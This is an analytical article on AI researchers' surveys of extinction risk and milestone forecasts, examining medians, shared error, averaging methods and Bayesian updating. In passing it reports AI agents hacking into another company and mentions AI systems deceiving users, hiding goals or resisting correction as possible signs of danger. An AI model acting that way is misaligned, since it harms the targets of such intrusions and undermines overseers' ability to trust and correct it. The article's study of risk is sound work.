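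The same review recommends treating AI forecasts the way defence planners treat the risk of an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Planners prepare for such an attack without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. To prepare for an AI catastrophe, it may be enough to know that many informed people consider one possible, and the difference between medians of 5% and 10% hardly matters.

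### How the milestone forecasts have turned out

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect AI's future. Researchers don't learn from training a language model how governments react to accidents, or whether an army would give a machine control of its weapons.

Respondents should be better at forecasting AI's abilities. In the 2023 survey, they estimated when 39 specific tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. The table compares four forecasts with events up to late 2026.

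| Milestone | Forecast in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | At least a 50% chance by 2028 | Probably feasible already |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model without human help | At least a 50% chance by 2028 | Probably feasible already |
| Prove publishable mathematical theorems | 50% chance reached only after 2033 | Apparently feasible, pending checks by mathematicians |
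| HLMI | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Not achieved |

The verdicts on the first two tasks are inferred from harder tasks that AI systems have done. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A lab with such systems could presumably build one that could set up a payment site or fine-tune a language model.

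Researchers seem to have been much too cautious about mathematics. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI is already solving problems that had been open for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced further results and released a collection of manuscripts (cited in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). OpenAI has warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web. But if even a few of the results are correct and original, the milestone arrived at least seven years before the date by which researchers gave it even odds.

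The HLMI forecast is much harder to judge. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so its absence then won't count against them. Like a forecast of extinction, a single 10% forecast can't be tested in isolation.

Researchers have also revised dates in the other direction, with respondents in the later surveys giving later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey. This may mean the 2016 respondents expected progress too soon, but the method could explain part of the change. AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on the list, including any it thought AI could already do. Some respondents would still have given dates a few years away for those, so the forecast date could move later even though the task was already feasible.

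### Why milestones don't test the extinction answers

Suppose two researchers are both 90% sure that HLMI will arrive, and both think that nothing less powerful could cause the catastrophe. One gives HLMI a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, and the other gives it a 50% chance. Their answers to the general question should be

0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45,

or 0.9% and 45%. They could agree on the date of every milestone in the survey, and get every date right, without giving anyone a reason to prefer one answer to the other. They disagree about whether advanced AI would pursue harmful goals, and whether people would notice in time and be able to stop it. None of the dated milestones above tests any of this.

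Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also suggest that people can expect fast AI progress without expecting catastrophe. The panel estimated when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress, but those in the institute's 2022 tournament, who may have been different people, gave AI extinction a much lower probability than the experts did. Short-run accuracy in the tournament was also uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk.

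Mistakes about milestones may still affect the extinction answers indirectly. Experts on the same panel gave a higher probability of a large catastrophe if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. If ESPAI respondents think the same way and underestimated the pace in 2023, many of them would now give higher answers. The 2023 medians would then be out of date, but the new answers wouldn't necessarily be closer to the truth.

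### When a quarter say 1% and a quarter say 25%

In the 2024 survey, a quarter of the answers were 1% or less, half were 10% or less and a quarter were 25% or more. The political commentator Richard Hanania cites these figures and asks what a non-expert should do with them. He writes that people can usually trust an expert consensus, but that AI researchers "can't agree on anything".

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed even more widely. Among its 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of debate and a financial incentive to persuade one another.

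Disagreement about the size of the risk doesn't always affect what people should do. A commenter on Hanania's article argues that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies, since in either case the aim should be to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. This argument is convincing for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as testing AI systems before release, even if the estimates are 1% and 25%. It is less convincing for a worldwide ban on a technology that might cure many diseases, because someone who thinks the risk is 1% might accept it for the sake of the cures. The argument fails if the low estimate is one in a million.

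### Do thousands of errors cancel out?

Grace accepts that researchers who disagree this much must, on average, be fairly inaccurate individually. She adds that their combined judgement could still be good, which is true in some circumstances. If a thousand people guess the number of sweets in a jar, some guess too high and others too low, and their average may be closer than almost any single guess.

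Each answer can be written as

*xᵢ* = *t* + *b* + *eᵢ*,

where *t* is the best estimate that anyone could make from the evidence, *b* is an error that everyone shares and *eᵢ* is the respondent's own error. Averaging gets rid of the individual errors if they are independent. The 2023 answers to the general question had a standard deviation of 23 points, so in an average of 1,321 answers the individual errors would typically leave a mistake of only

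23 / √1,321 ≈ 0.6

percentage points. The shared error *b* doesn't shrink at all. If everyone's answer is ten points too high, the average is ten points too high, however many people take part. Nor can anyone detect *b* from the spread of the answers, because adding the same amount to every answer leaves the spread unchanged.

Even without a shared error, the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average of the 2024 survey's lower and upper quartiles, 1% and 25%, is 13%. Their geometric average, the square root of their product, is 5%. The ordinary average makes sense if people's errors add to or subtract from the true figure, and the geometric average makes sense if their errors multiply or divide it. Nobody knows which better describes researchers' errors about extinction.

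Some features of ESPAI favour independent answers. Respondents answer alone, don't see anyone else's estimates and have no group to impress. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters who are scored give high estimates to be safe, because the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens. This incentive can't affect ESPAI respondents, since nobody scores their answers.

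The respondents work in the same field, read many of the same papers and may have seen news reports about the survey's earlier medians. They all answer the extinction questions in percentages, a format that may push everyone's estimates upwards. If people who worry about AI are more likely to take the survey, that will raise the average just as a shared error would. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world. That belief can also make it easy to imagine AI doing great harm.

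The combined forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which shows that a whole field's views can shift at once. Much of that shift may have been a sensible reaction to ChatGPT and other new systems. But nearly everyone surveyed in 2022 lacked the same information about what was coming, and averaging their answers couldn't supply it.

Averaging forecasts is most useful when the forecasters know different things. A farmer, a grain trader and a meteorologist may each have separate information about next year's wheat price, and averaging their forecasts combines it. But people often disagree about AI because they interpret the same information differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions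 about risk. Averaging their answers mostly produces a midpoint between those interpretations.

Agreement doesn't show that people reached their estimates independently either. The 241 language models that Kauk questioned gave estimates much closer together than the researchers', with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But those estimates probably reflect the models' training data, so asking another hundred models would add very little evidence. Researchers are surely more independent than that, but nobody has measured how much more.

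The milestone forecasts offer a way to measure shared error. Once it is clear when a task became feasible, anyone with the survey data can check whether researchers' errors fell on both sides of the true date. If nearly everyone predicted that AI would produce publishable theorems much later than it did, their errors on that question did not cancel out. That would be a reason for caution about the extinction answers too, although the shared error there could be in either direction.

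### Steady medians may be robust or just insensitive

Grace treats the similar medians on the four extinction questions as a strength. She argues that if researchers give similar answers however AI Impacts words the question, the finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction doesn't depend on how any one question is worded.

The ESPAI questions all ask about some version of an AI catastrophe, and nobody knows how much their correct answers differ. Similar medians may therefore mean that the correct answers are similar, or that respondents give roughly the same number whatever the question. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a question whose correct answer is known to be very different, rather than another question about AI catastrophe.

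Respondents' answers did change somewhat with the wording. The 100-year limit lowered the share giving at least 10%, as it should have, but naming loss of control as the cause raised the mean, even though a narrower question shouldn't get higher estimates. The median can stay at 5% through even larger changes, so a steady median is poor evidence that opinions are stable.

To tell robustness from insensitivity, AI Impacts would need to ask questions whose correct answers are clearly very different. It could ask a random group of respondents how likely advances in battery technology are to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. If the median were close to zero, the 5% for AI would reflect a judgement about AI in particular. If it were 3% or 4%, most of the 5% would probably be what people answer when they can imagine a disaster but don't expect it.

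Comparing each person's answers to the outcome-list question and the general question would not be enough to show who has a firm, well-considered view. A researcher who answers 5% to every question about remote disasters would also give the same answer to both.

There is some evidence that people don't use one stock number for every question. The college graduates in the tournament's comparison group gave a lower figure for extinction caused by AI than for extinction from any cause. The 2026 panel's experts also gave higher answers for later deadlines, though if they saw the deadlines together, they may have spaced out their answers to be consistent.

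### How much a median should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows what all these arguments are about. Let "serious danger" mean that advanced AI, built much as companies build it now, would very probably end in catastrophe. For someone who has just learned that the survey's median is 5%,

new odds = old odds × (chance of a 5% median if the danger is real) / (chance of a 5% median if it isn't).

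The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. As an example with invented figures, suppose a person gives serious danger a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, and thinks a 5% median is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The new odds are 3 to 99, so their belief rises to about 3%. If they think the median is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and their belief stays at 1%.

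| Belief before the survey | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.2% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% |
| 20% | 1/3 | 7.7% |

The survey's 5% is not in the last column. The median researcher's answer of 5% is a reason to adopt 5% as one's own estimate only if one thinks the researchers have already weighed everything relevant and done it well.

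The likelihood ratio would be 1 if researchers typed 5% for any disaster they could imagine, and above 1 if their answers depended at least partly on signs of danger, such as AI systems that deceive their users or resist correction. Researchers are well placed to notice such signs, and their answers respond somewhat to what the question asks, so a ratio a little above 1 seems more reasonable than exactly 1. A large ratio is hard to justify because nobody can show that researchers' estimates are higher when the danger is greater.

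The ratio can also be below 1, as in the last row. Someone may think that most people building AI would be terrified if it were about to destroy humanity, and so be reassured that half of researchers answer 5% or less. Someone else may have assumed that researchers dismiss the idea, and will find the same median alarming. Both could be reasoning well, because they had different expectations of how researchers would answer.

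AI Impacts has now run four editions of the survey, but after the first, a further median of 5% or 10% should change a reader's belief much less. The editions draw on the same field and use much the same questions, so most of what could make one edition misleading could make them all misleading. If each edition independently justified a likelihood ratio of 3, the four together would raise a belief of 1% to 45%.

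### What the surveys show about researchers

Grace's best argument for the surveys doesn't require accurate forecasts. The surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk. She writes that people have often assumed or claimed that nobody in the field is, which would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true.

This conclusion holds despite nearly all the objections to the medians. In 2023, over a thousand researchers who had published in leading AI venues gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. That would still be true if all of the roughly 15,000 people who didn't reply had answered 0%. The UCL survey's open question did not suggest extinction, yet about 125 researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

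Learning that some experts are worried removes a reason for confidence but doesn't by itself provide a reason for alarm. A passenger who had assumed that every engineer trusted a bridge would be right to want an inspection after hearing that many had doubts, but couldn't infer from those doubts how likely the bridge was to fall. Grace similarly concludes that the answers are a reason for serious investigation.

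By September 2026, it was widely known that some people in AI were worried about extinction. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about it, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, as the Los Angeles Times reported. A few outspoken employees could be unusual, but Portfolio argues that the AI Impacts results show the worry was already measurable years earlier in a much wider group of researchers.

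The surveys also count against the claim that AI researchers expect doom. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Many researchers evidently think AI will probably turn out well but could turn out terribly.

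More precise medians wouldn't explain why respondents chose their answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. A published count of the reasons respondents wrote in ESPAI's comment boxes would show how many people who answer 10% worry about something researchers could test, such as whether AI systems hide their goals, and how many just think anything might happen.
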